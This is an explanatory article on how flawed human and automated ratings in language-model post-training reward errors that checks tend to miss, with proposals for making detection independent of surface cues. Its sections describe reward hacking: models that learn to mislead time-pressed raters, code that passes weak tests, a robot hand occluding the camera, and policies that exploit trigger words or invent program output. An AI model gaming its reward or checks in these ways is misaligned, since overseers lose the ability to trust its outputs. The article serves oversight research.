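# Making the detection of AI errors independent of how an answer looks

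## How ratings train a language model

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a short word or a piece of one) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. The resulting model can continue a document but is poor at answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example using Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. After only this first training, the model completes a sentence about who was US president in 2006 with the right name, then continues with other politicians, executive orders and a remark about the calendar for 2009. A version with further training names the president, adds his dates in office and stops.

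That further training, known as post-training, relies heavily on ratings. The model writes answers, a person or a program scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that it produces answers like the high-scoring ones more often. This works well when the scores are right, but if a wrong answer gets a good score, the model becomes more likely to give it. If the errors that raters miss share a visible feature, such as a tidy layout, training can gradually lead the model to make more errors of that kind.

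### The loop

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and score. Its practitioners call the model in training the *policy*, and the number that an answer earns its *reward*. One turn of the loop goes like this:

1. The policy receives a prompt and writes several answers to it. (They differ because the policy picks each token partly at random.)
2. A check gives each answer a reward.
3. An algorithm changes the policy's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output, so that the tokens of well-rewarded answers become more probable and those of badly rewarded answers less so.

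These steps repeat with new prompts for thousands of rounds. Whether an answer is true affects training only in step 2, and only as far as the check can detect it.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the verdicts behind step 2 come from people. A *rater*, often a contractor hired through a data company, typically sees two answers to one prompt and marks the better one. People are too slow to score every answer in a training run, so developers use their verdicts to train a second model, the *reward model*, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. The usual method turns the gap between two answers' scores into a prediction of the rater's choice:

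P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The reward model predicts that a rater is equally likely to pick answer A or B if their scores are equal, and that the rater picks A about 88% of the time if A leads by 2 points. Training adjusts the model so that these predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The trained model then stands in for the raters. Lambert stresses that the preferred answer only has to beat the other answer shown, so both can be wrong.

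In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model called a *judge* replaces the human rater. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, an early large-scale case, had a model choose between two answers according to a written principle. Newer set-ups often give the judge a rubric, which is a list of criteria for that one prompt. Judges are used largely because they are cheaper. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a single human preference label costs from $1 to more than $10, and an AI label less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are consistent but biased, so a judge's mistakes tend to repeat.

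Some tasks can be scored without anyone's opinion. A script can compare the final number in a mathematics answer with the known solution, or run code on trial inputs whose correct outputs are known (unit tests), and return 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Training on these scores is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Such rewards are harder to exploit than a reward model, but a faulty program can still earn them if the tests miss its errors. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a programming model on a reward that required a program to pass only two simple tests, because their human raters checked code in roughly that way. The full set averaged 34 tests per problem.

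The *first check* is the low-effort judgment, from any source, that every output receives. A *missed error* is a wrong output that passes the first check.

### Scoring an answer against its siblings

A reward of 0.7 means little by itself. On an easy prompt it may be the worst answer of the batch, on a hard one the best. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, deals with this by comparing answers to the same prompt with one another. *COPO* (2025), a paper on a variant of the method, gives the rule in plain terms: answers with rewards above the group's average become more likely, and answers below it less likely. For a group of G answers with rewards r_1 to r_G, the *advantage* of answer i is

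A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. Every token in the answer gets the same advantage. The algorithm caps how much a single update can gain from shifting any token's probability, and many implementations add a penalty for drifting away from the model that training started from.

If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Lambert reports that many developers therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

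### One wrong dose

In an invented example, a hospital's discharge letter puts an elderly patient on 2.5 mg of apixaban, a blood thinner, twice a day. The policy writes four summaries of the letter for the patient's family doctor. Summary A looks excellent, with clear headings, a medication table and a page reference to the letter beside each item, but it wrongly gives the dose as 5 mg. The figure doesn't look odd, because 5 mg is the more usual dose of apixaban. Summary B has the right dose and is written in two plain paragraphs. Summary C breaks off halfway, and Summary D leaves out the diagnosis.

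A rater reads A for three minutes, finds it clear and accepts it. The rater also accepts B, but rejects C and D. For simplicity, the reward is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. The right-hand columns show what would have happened if the rater had compared the dose with the letter.

| Summary | Reward after three minutes | Advantage | Reward with the dose checked | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
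| A: polished, wrong dose | 1 | +1.00 | 0 | −0.58 |
| B: plain, right dose | 1 | +1.00 | 1 | +1.73 |
| C: breaks off | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.58 |
| D: no diagnosis | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.58 |

So the missed error makes training push the model towards summary A instead of away from it. It also weakens the push towards B, the only summary a doctor could safely use. Since every token in A has the same advantage, the "5" in the dose column gets the same boost as the headings.

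A single mistake like this hardly matters among hundreds of thousands of answers, but in RLHF the rater's verdict also becomes training data for the reward model, which learns whatever features help to predict acceptance. It can learn to recognize a medication table more easily than it can learn to check whether the table agrees with page four of a letter, and in this case the rater's verdict did not depend on that agreement anyway. The reward model then scores thousands of summaries that no person reads.

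Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a policy gains reward by exploiting flaws in the check instead of doing the task. The term does not imply intent. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) describes a simulated robotic hand whose raters used flat images to judge its attempts to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, because on the screen that looked the same as reaching for it.

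Wen and colleagues distinguish three quantities that people tend to lump together as "the reward": whether the answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves of it, and the score it receives in training. Training directly increases only the score, and the other two rise only to the extent that they agree with it.

### Why raters miss errors

The most obvious reason is lack of time. Wen and colleagues gave their raters three minutes to judge an answer about a passage that averaged about 5,000 tokens. A passage of that length is perhaps 3,700 words and takes a quarter of an hour to read at an ordinary speed, so most raters must have skimmed. They had ten minutes to judge a program. The researchers had trained and screened the raters, and on the reading task paid them $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. Even so, before any reinforcement learning, the raters accepted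 between 41% and 47% of the wrong answers about the passages, depending on the set-up. Time pressure may well be worse in commercial rating because, as Casper and colleagues point out, raters often earn a fixed sum per item and so have a reason to hurry.

Raters may also lack the expertise to judge an answer. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of deciding whether a 75-year-old woman with an irregular heartbeat, kidney disease and a history of falls should take the blood thinner warfarin. A model can write a sensible-sounding paragraph that weighs the risk of stroke against the risk of bleeding, but a lay rater cannot tell whether it is right. Even an experienced doctor would need time and close attention to judge it.

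Hiring doctors as raters would help, but doctors also miss many errors. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, four of which contained planted errors. According to Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to deal with the errors adequately. The trade magazine Medical Economics reported that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error. The study was small, and answering patient messages is a different job from rating answers for training. But *CARE* (2026), which tested a tool that flags gaps in medical summaries, found a similar problem on a task much closer to the discharge letter. Clinicians who compared the source and the AI summary side by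 side, without help from the tool, found about half of the omitted content.

Experience gives some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced readers, the share fell less, but still dropped from 82.3% to 45.5%.

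Looking things up takes time. To catch the wrong dose in summary A, the rater has to find the right page of the letter and compare one cell of a table with one line of text. To judge whether the letter itself makes sense, the rater would also need a drug reference and the patient's kidney results. That might take five or ten minutes for one item out of thirty, and nothing on the screen marks the dose as the item to check. More time does not fully solve the problem. In a study by Saunders and colleagues, cited by Casper and colleagues, raters with no time limit still missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries.

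LLM judges don't get tired, but they are worse at detecting missing facts than added or altered ones. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judge designs on clinical notes, using a clean version of each note and a version with one error. When the error was an added or altered fact, the judges scored the flawed version below the clean one 79% to 94% of the time. When the error was a missing fact, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Such a judge would probably do better on the altered dose in summary A than on a summary that left the drug out.

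### The price of checking everything

Suppose that a training run makes 1,000 updates, each on 64 prompts with 8 answers per prompt, for a total of 512,000 answers. At Lambert's prices, AI verdicts on all of them would cost at most about $5,000, and human labels at $1 each would cost about half a million dollars (roughly the size of what he describes as a smaller contract for human preference data). If a clinician paid $100 an hour spent 20 minutes verifying each answer, the checking would cost about $17 million and take 170,000 hours, or a year's work for some 85 people. These figures cover one run, and developers do many. The assumptions are rough, but no plausible adjustment would bring the price of the thorough check close to that of the cheap one. Wen and colleagues likewise regard verdicts from experts without time limits as too expensive for large-scale training.

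So every output gets a cheap check, and at most a few get a thorough one. That leaves some choice about which few, and about what the cheap check consists of. Four designs use this room to make the chance of catching an error depend less on the visible features of the answer that contains it, a dependence known here as the *detection pattern*:

- **Random deep audits:** the developer draws some of the accepted outputs at random and has experts verify them slowly and in full.
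- **Spot-checks spread over hard domains:** the developer divides the budget for careful checking among subjects and levels of difficulty in advance, so that areas where errors are hard to spot get a guaranteed share.
- **Hiding formatting and citations:** the rater sees the answer only after software has removed such features or made them uniform across answers.
- **Critic models:** a separate model writes an account of the answer's flaws for the rater or judge to read before giving a verdict.

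These designs come from separate lines of work, and nobody proposed them together. Dividing a sample into groups, for example, is an old technique from survey statistics, while critic models grew out of research on how people can supervise AI systems on tasks they struggle to judge unaided. The studies behind the designs therefore measure different things, and a good result for one design is not evidence that it would work as well combined with the others.

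## What it means for error detection to follow surface cues

Suppose two summaries of the discharge letter contain the same wrong apixaban dose. One gives it in a medication table with page references, the other in a plain sentence. If raters notice the error 60% of the time in the plain summary and 20% of the time in the one with the table, detection depends on how the summary looks, even though the error would do the patient the same harm in both cases.

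The *detection pattern* is this dependence written as a function. For a wrong output whose visible features are x,

d(x) = P(the check catches the error | the output is wrong and has features x)

In the example, d(plain) = 0.6 and d(table) = 0.2. Automated checks also detect errors more reliably in some answers than in others. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty automated rewards, Gupta and Joshi (2026) mention a mathematics checker that accepts answers off by one when the correct answer is 10,000 or more, but rejects them when the correct answer has four digits.

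Detection is *decorrelated* from surface cues if d(x) is the same for every x, among errors of equal severity. The condition about severity is there because a good check should catch a tenfold overdose more often than a misspelled street name. (In statistical terms the definition asks for independence, which is stricter than zero correlation.)

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls a check's mistakes random if, once you know whether an output is correct, nothing else about the prompt or output helps to predict whether the check will get it wrong, and systematic otherwise. Decorrelation is a weaker requirement than randomness because it covers only missed errors and only the listed features, so a check can pass the decorrelation test and still make systematic mistakes. For instance, training with one of the judges that overlooked missing facts in clinical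 notes would favour leaving a drug out over getting its dose wrong, even if the two summaries looked alike. Measurements of a detection pattern should therefore record the kind of error as well as how the output looks.

### Two types of error over ten rounds

Suppose half of a policy's errors are type A, such as a wrong dose in plain prose, and half are type B, such as a wrong dose in a table. The two types are equally serious, but the check catches 90% of type A errors and 20% of type B. If an output gets a reward of 1 when it passes and 0 when the check catches it, outputs with type A errors average 0.1 and those with type B errors average 0.8.

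The *exponential-weights update* is a simple model of training. Each round, it multiplies each type's share by e^(η × that type's average reward), where η is the step size, then rescales the shares to add up to 1. With η = 0.5, each round multiplies the ratio of type B to type A by e^(0.5 × 0.7), or about 1.42.

| Rounds of training | Type B as a share of errors | Share of all errors that the check catches |
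|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 55% |
| 1 | 59% | 49% |
| 2 | 67% | 43% |
| 5 | 85% | 30% |
| 10 | 97% | 22% |

The check is exactly as good after ten rounds as it was at the start, and still catches 90% of one type and 20% of the other. Overall detection falls because the policy now makes mostly the errors that the check is bad at. In general, after t rounds,

(share of B / share of A) = (starting ratio) × e^(η × t × (d_A − d_B))

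so the shift depends on the gap between the two detection rates. If the check catches 55% of both types, the gap is zero, both types earn 0.45, and the mix stays at half and half. A developer who measured only the overall detection rate before training would get 55% for either check and have no reason to prefer one.

The flat check also removes more errors. Suppose half the outputs are correct and always pass, and the errors are again split equally between the two types. After ten rounds, 94% of outputs are correct with the flat check, compared with 84% with the uneven check, where nearly all the remaining outputs are type B errors. Correct answers displace type B errors slowly under the uneven check because a type B error earns 0.8, almost as much as a correct answer.

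Real training is more complicated than this. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) gives the exponential update as a standard form of the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory, and connects it with policy-gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows that when ordinary gradient ascent is applied to a mixture of behaviours, the score behind each behaviour's probability changes at a rate equal to its current share times the difference between its reward and the average reward. With two types of error, this moves the mix in the same direction as the exponential update, but ever more slowly as one type takes over. In a language model, the two types also share parameters, and a penalty for drifting from the starting model may limit the shift. The figures of ten rounds and 97% are therefore an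 illustration, but the direction of the shift doesn't depend on these details.

The policy needs no intention or foresight for any of this, or even a representation of a rater. It produces both types of error by chance, one receives more reward, and the update makes that one more common. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), makes the same point about AI systems that do safety research. It argues that even if a system is not covertly pursuing a hidden goal, training for human approval should concentrate the remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. The paper does not measure this effect, but the arithmetic above supports the argument.

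### Accuracy, secrecy and timing

Decorrelation is easy to confuse with accuracy, but a check can have either without the other. One that catches 95% of type A errors and 85% of type B is accurate but correlated with error type, while one that catches 55% of each is decorrelated but inaccurate. Under the update above, ten rounds with the more accurate check raise type B from 50% to 62% of errors and lower overall detection from 90% to 89%. Even if training continued until every error was type B, that check would still catch 85% of them. A developer choosing between the two should therefore take the more accurate one, despite its correlation with error type. Decorrelation matters most when a check misses many errors, as cheap checks do.

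*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) distinguishes a judge's *bias*, a preference for features irrelevant to the task, from its *errors*, which come from a lack of knowledge or reasoning ability. The distinction helps in choosing how to repair a judge, because hiding an answer's formatting won't give the judge knowledge it lacks. However, a judge with no bias in this sense can still fall short of decorrelation. If it knows a lot about arithmetic and little about drug interactions, the topic of an output still predicts whether the judge will catch an error in it.

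Keeping the rating rules secret does not remove a pattern from the ratings, because the policy learns from rewards, which carry the pattern whether or not anyone publishes the rules. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, human raters judged the trained policy's programs with their own tests, usually three to five per program, which had played no part in the training. Wrong programs from the trained model could pass all of these tests, whereas wrong programs from the starting model typically failed the first. The raters' tests were effectively secret, but they resembled the two simple tests behind the reward. Publishing a rule can also be harmless. If a developer announced that a random number generator picks one accepted output in twenty for expert verification, the announcement would not help a wrong output get through.

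Randomizing only when a check happens does not change which errors it can find. Suppose a developer runs the original check on a random half of the outputs and accepts the other half unseen. No feature of an output predicts whether it will be checked. But the check now catches 45% of type A errors and 10% of type B, so type B errors still receive more reward. Because the gap has halved, the shift toward type B takes twice as long, but after twenty rounds type B again makes up 97% of errors. Random timing helps only if the check itself can find type B errors.

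### A coin flip, a complete check and an honest cue

A rater who flips a coin catches half of all errors, whether they sit in tables or in prose and whatever their subject. That satisfies the definition perfectly and is useless, since the rater also rejects half of the correct answers. For random mistakes, Gupta and Joshi give a formula for how much of the training signal survives:

J = 1 − (share of wrong outputs accepted) − (share of correct outputs rejected)

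For the coin, J is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the policy has nothing to learn from. Decorrelation is useful only if the check accepts correct outputs more often than wrong ones. Anyone who reports a flat detection pattern should also report how often the check rejects correct outputs.

A program that accurately compares every answer with the known correct one catches every error, whatever the output looks like, so d(x) = 1 everywhere. Its behavior is entirely predictable, but this does no harm because, unlike the check in the two-type example, it has no regular pattern of missed errors. Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, comes close to complete detection in practice, but as Gupta and Joshi point out, it certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement. If someone has translated the original problem into Lean wrongly, a valid proof of the wrong statement will pass.

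The hardest case to judge is a cue that really does signal quality. Suppose half of 1,000 answers have citations, and 50 of the 500 cited answers are wrong, compared with 150 of the 500 uncited ones. A rater with limited time concentrates on the uncited answers, catching 80% of the errors there but only 20% of those in the cited answers, for a total of 130 out of 200. If the same rater spread the effort evenly and caught half of the errors in each group, the total would be 100. Following the cue is therefore the better policy for sorting a fixed set of answers, and it seems wrong to call it a defect.

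In training, however, the pile is not fixed. A policy can attach a citation to a wrong answer about as easily as to a right one. If all 200 errors eventually come with citations and the rater's habits stay the same, the rater catches 40 of them, while the even-handed approach catches 100. So the definition is right to count this habit as a pattern, provided that the policy can produce the cue without the quality that used to go with it. Some cues are hard to fake, such as a calculation that a program can rerun, but rerunning it amounts to checking the content.

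Surface cues may also carry less information than people suppose. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) compared 858 correct and 2,161 wrong short answers, all given with high confidence by a small model running on the user's own device. None of the 15 user-visible features tested, including length, readability, hedging and stated confidence, usefully separated the right answers from the wrong ones. The largest effect size was 0.052, where anything below 0.147 counts as negligible. However, the study covered only one small model, and short answers leave little room for cues.

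People can even take a cue as a sign of more errors when it accompanies fewer. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed several models to answer either authoritatively or hesitantly, and asked crowdworkers to mark the errors. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers annotated 300 examples for each type of error more carefully themselves. The crowdworkers reported more factual errors in hesitant answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because hesitant answers were shorter and made fewer claims. The crowdworkers also overlooked more of the factual errors in assertive answers than they did otherwise. This is one of the few direct comparisons of what errors human raters catch when a visible feature of AI-written text varies, but it is imperfect because the researchers served as the experts and the instructions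 may have changed more than the tone.

### Measuring a pattern

Ordinary rating data cannot reveal a detection pattern, because nobody knows how many errors the raters missed. The way round this is to plant errors. A full measurement would go as follows:

1. Experts verify a set of outputs and insert one error of known kind and severity into most of them, leaving the rest correct.
2. The developer makes several versions of each output that differ only in surface features, such as table or prose, cited or uncited, long or short. Each rater sees one version, chosen at random.
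3. An analyst fits a statistical model that predicts, from the surface features alone, whether a rater caught the error, and tests it on errors left out of the fitting. If it predicts no better than the overall detection rate does, the pattern is flat as far as those features go.
4. After training, the developer repeats the exercise with outputs from the new policy.

By the usual statistical conventions, distinguishing a 60% detection rate from a 40% one takes about 100 planted errors in each group. That is feasible for a handful of features. If the developer varies the features independently of one another, the same 200 outputs can test all of them, although testing interactions between features would take more.

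Planting errors is an old idea. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on academic publishing, describes an experiment in which researchers put nine major errors into papers that a journal had already accepted, then sent three such papers to reviewers for the medical journal BMJ. More than 400 reviewers read each paper, and on average they found about three of the nine errors. Airports do something similar every day. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that software projects pictures of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray images of real luggage, partly to keep screeners alert and partly to identify those who miss too much.

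*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) tested whether AI reviewers' error detection changed when surface features varied but the errors stayed the same. It used 145 errors planted in 55 machine-learning papers, each contradicted by evidence elsewhere in the paper. Two older open-weight models together caught 12% of the errors, or 22% when the prompt told them to cross-check the claims. These rates are weak evidence about current models. Attributing a paper to a prestigious or an obscure institution made no difference to detection. Adding the figures to the text lowered the detection rate from 18% to 14% for one model and from 11% to 6% for the other, even though some of the errors were about the figures.

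Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) applied the same logic to reward models in *RM-Bench*. They took pairs of a right and a wrong answer, had a language model rewrite each answer in three styles (concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting), and compared every style of the right answer with every style of the wrong one. In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to the correct answer that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement", which makes the answer wrong, lowered the score only to 4.47, and adding a further clause to the wrong answer raised it to 4.66. When the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, even leading reward models of the time picked the right one only 46.6% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. Those scores are now out of date, but researchers still use this method of comparison, as in *Patterning in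 Practice* (2026), which tries to remove such biases.

More often, studies vary the kind of error without changing how the output looks. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) found that a model reviewing work in a fresh session caught 48% of factual errors and 13% of contextual ones. *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark of cultural mistakes in model answers, found judges more sensitive to surface or easily verified errors than to those that require local knowledge to interpret. Such differences can influence training just as a surface cue can, but they do not show whether a table or a citation would have changed the result.

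Planted errors may also be unlike real ones. In the airport system, artefacts sometimes make the projected weapons look unrealistic, and a planted error that looks out of place in a text would make raters seem more alert than they are. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) gives an idea of the size of the problem. Automatic methods that detected 88% to 97% of the false answers in a standard benchmark detected only 69% to 78% of the ones people wrote for a different set of questions. False answers that a language model wrote for those questions were about as hard to detect as the ones people wrote, so the gap seems to come from how easy a particular test set is.

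The prediction in step 3 has the least published work behind it. In the closest study, *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier for each of ten judges to predict whether that judge's score would be close to a human expert's, using features such as word count, readability and topic. They then used the classifiers to choose which judges to consult on each item, and the resulting scores agreed with the experts better than those of any single judge or fixed panel. Judges' failures must therefore be predictable to some extent. But the classifiers also used numerical representations of the text's meaning, and they predicted disagreement in either direction, so the result does not show that surface cues alone predict missed errors.

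*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gives further evidence that misses are not random. The study compared 84 high-confidence errors by one automated judge with three language models' verdicts on the same items. Of those 252 verdicts, 218 repeated the error, where 121 were expected. One possible explanation in the paper is that the wording of the criterion leads every judge to the same answer, which is wrong when the human label departs from that wording. Whatever the cause, the outcome depends on something about the item, and adding more judges of this sort would not spread the errors much more evenly across items.

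Nobody appears to have published a model that uses surface features to predict which errors human raters of AI-written text miss. Radiology has similar models. *Using Radiomics-Based Machine Learning to Create Targeted Test Sets* describes a feasibility study in which a model used image features to predict which mammograms most readers in a group were likely to misjudge, so that teachers could build practice sets from them. A follow-up, *Radiomic analysis of cohort-specific diagnostic errors in reading dense mammograms*, studied dense breast tissue, where mistakes are more common. The same approach should work for text, and a company with a large archive of ratings and some expert re-checks could probably try it within weeks.

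Repeating the measurement after training matters because a pattern that looks minor at the start may grow. Egashira and colleagues note that a check's miss rate stays constant during training if its mistakes are random but can change if they are systematic, as overall detection does in the two-type example. *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a UK AI Security Institute post about debates between AI systems with a human judge, notes that people may be wrong on only a tiny fraction of the questions they normally meet, but training can produce a very different set of questions, drawn mostly from that fraction. Step 4 should therefore include expert checks on a random sample of what the trained policy writes, since errors planted by people may not include the kinds of error the policy has come to specialize in.

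Gupta and Joshi recommend that every study report a check's error rates on the policy's own outputs at both the start and the end of training. Wen and colleagues did this with human raters, using questions the model got wrong both before and after training. In one set-up, the share of wrong answers the raters accepted rose from 41% to 65%. These overall rates show how far detection fell, but not which visible features it had come to depend on.

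## What training does with errors that a check reliably misses

The case for paying to decorrelate a check rests on three claims:

1. Checks miss some kinds of error much more often than others.
2. Training finds the kinds that get through and makes them more common.
3. The same number of missed errors would do less harm if nothing about an output predicted them.

The two-type example assumes that the check catches some errors more often than others, and the rest follows by arithmetic. Real training might not follow that arithmetic, for instance because the policy never produces the kind of error that the check misses. A fair number of training experiments are relevant to this question. Most use an automated check on tasks with known answers, so that researchers can count the missed errors.

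### How automated checks err

In the studies that Gupta and Joshi surveyed, whether a check mostly accepted wrong answers or rejected right ones depended largely on what it tested. Programs that match a final answer against a key rarely accept a wrong one. On mathematics, at least 99% of the answers they accept are right, but they accept only 86% to 93% of the right answers. On general science questions, they accept only 35% to 58% of the right answers. The cause is often trivial, as when a program that compares text treats "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct.

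Unit tests tend to err by accepting wrong code. One automated attacker looked for wrong patches that would pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, and found one for 28.5% of the tasks it tried.

LLM judges also lean towards accepting answers. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, one judge accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers, while a rule-based program accepted none. Some judges accept an "answer" consisting of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. Llama-3-70B did so about 81% of the time on average and OpenAI's o1 6% of the time, though both are now old models. Nine leading judges had so many mistakes in common that together they were about as useful as two independent ones.

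There is strong evidence that automated checks err in regular ways. Direct evidence for human raters is more limited, and the comparison of assertive and hesitant answers by Hosking and colleagues is still among the best.

### Arithmetic with a damaged check

To find out what training does with errors that a check reliably misses, Egashira and colleagues deliberately introduced faults into a perfect check. The task was to work out sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can mark these without error, so the researchers could compare the reward with whether the answers were actually correct at every stage of training.

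They trained two fairly small models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 updates. Each update used 64 newly generated sums with four answers per sum, so a policy could not get by on remembered answers. The researchers set the difficulty so that the models began with about a fifth of the sums right and would reach about 90% with an undamaged check. Then they introduced one fault at a time:

- **Random mistakes.** The check accepted 20% or 50% of wrong answers by chance, or rejected 20% or 50% of right ones.
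- **Regular wrong rejections.** The check rejected right answers that contained a common code for displaying formulas. Other versions rejected right answers that lacked the code, or that were in English.
- **Regular missed errors.** The check accepted any number within a certain distance of the right one, or any answer at all that contained a chosen word.

After training, the researchers tested each model on 500 new sums, with 16 attempts per sum. The table gives the percentage of correct attempts for some of the faults.

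| Check used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No fault | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers with the formula code | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers less than 10% off | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
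| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random mistakes by the check mostly slowed learning. Even when it accepted half of all wrong answers, the two models lost only 3 and 6 points. But when it rejected half of OLMo's right answers, OLMo lost 13.5 points, which is more than a delay, at least within 500 updates.

When a check consistently rejected right answers in a particular format, the policy dropped that format and then learned more or less as usual, so the wrong rejections did little lasting damage. Even the check that rejected right answers in English, and so rejected nearly everything at first, only caused a longer delay. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo padded its answers with repeated English words so that the language detector failed to identify them as English. The policy can avoid wrong rejections only if it can change the feature that triggers them. If a check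 rejects every right answer in a subject, the policy gets no useful signal and its accuracy in that subject stalls.

Training went much worse when the check missed errors consistently. A check that accepted numbers close to the correct one was passing almost every wrong answer by about the fiftieth update. The four answers to a sum then all earned the same reward, so the model had nothing to learn from. Accuracy had risen by that point, but it stayed well below the level reached with the undamaged check. Egashira and colleagues call this a *plateau*, and use *collapse* for runs in which accuracy eventually falls, as it did with "python".

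The pattern held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a larger 32-billion-parameter model. But the researchers tested it on only one task, using checks with faults they wrote themselves, and real checks have several faults at once.

### Why "Certainly" and "python" had such different effects

The two faults differ, even though in both cases one word guarantees full reward. A policy could in principle add either word to an otherwise unchanged answer, but training reinforced the whole style of answer in which the word tended to occur.

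With "Certainly", the model learned to open with "Certainly!" and then usually solved the sum step by step. In the example above, it reached the correct answer, 79.637. With "python", it learned to write something like a Python program, followed by a block of invented output, and gave −33.054 for the same sum. The invented output replaced the working that would have led to the right answer. Because answers with invented output received full reward, the model gradually stopped doing the working.

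The two runs also did different kinds of damage. After the "Certainly" run, Qwen still solved 90% of the sums at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 91% after training with the undamaged check, so it had become less reliable without losing much ability. After the "python" run, it solved only 4% of the sums at least once, compared with 86% for the untrained model.

To make the difference measurable, Egashira and colleagues define the *conditional advantage* of a trigger t:

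C(t) = the average of A* over all outputs that contain t

Here A* is an output's advantage as an undamaged check would compute it. C(t) is positive if outputs with the trigger tend to be better than their siblings, and negative if they tend to be worse. The researchers then ran about 60 more training runs with OLMo, each with a different three-token phrase as the trigger. All the phrases occurred in 5% to 15% of the model's answers before training. Four of them illustrate the result:

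| Trigger phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | True reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

"Let me verify" and "reason step by" were about equally associated with bad answers, but the "let me verify" run ended close to normal while the "reason step by" run collapsed. The difference seems to be due to how common the phrases were. Answers containing "let me verify" were so rare that ordinary learning eliminated them before the faulty reward could make them more common. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the policy learned to repeat its instructions endlessly instead of answering. The two phrases associated with good answers both became more common and led to a plateau, regardless of how common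 they were at the start.

Most surface cues that sway raters are probably more like "Certainly" than "python", in that an answer can include them and still be correct. A medication table, for example, can list the right dose. If raters favor tables, the likelier harm is therefore that the policy stops getting more accurate once its tables are good enough to earn full reward. A cue does more damage if producing it replaces the work, for example if a policy learns to invent a plausible page reference instead of finding the real one.

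### Why the error rate before training is a poor guide

Egashira and colleagues give several reasons not to rely on a low rate of accepted wrong answers when deciding whether to use a check. In one comparison, one check accepted numbers that were slightly too high or too low, while another accepted errors in only one of these directions. The one-sided check accepted strictly fewer wrong answers, but the models trained with it ended up worse, especially OLMo. The researchers suggest that it pushed the models consistently towards overestimates or underestimates.

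The same fault can also ruin training for one policy without affecting another. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been through instruction training, never wrote the word "python" and learned as if the check were sound. When the word was "Certainly" instead, this model plateaued much lower than the base models had.

Some triggers are hard for the policy to hit. One experiment used a check that accepted any answer whose length fell within a certain range. In most versions, the check never accepted more than about 30% of wrong answers, because the policy had trouble producing answers of the right length. The worst results came from ranges around 300 tokens, roughly the length that answers settle at anyway.

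The reward curve gives no warning either. Suppose the share of outputs that a check accepts rises from 60% to 80% during training, while the share of accepted outputs that are wrong rises from 10% to 40%. Reward has gone up by 20 points, but the share of outputs that are correct has fallen from 54% to 48%. In general, with p for the share accepted and q for the wrong share among those, correctness falls whenever

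p × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of p)

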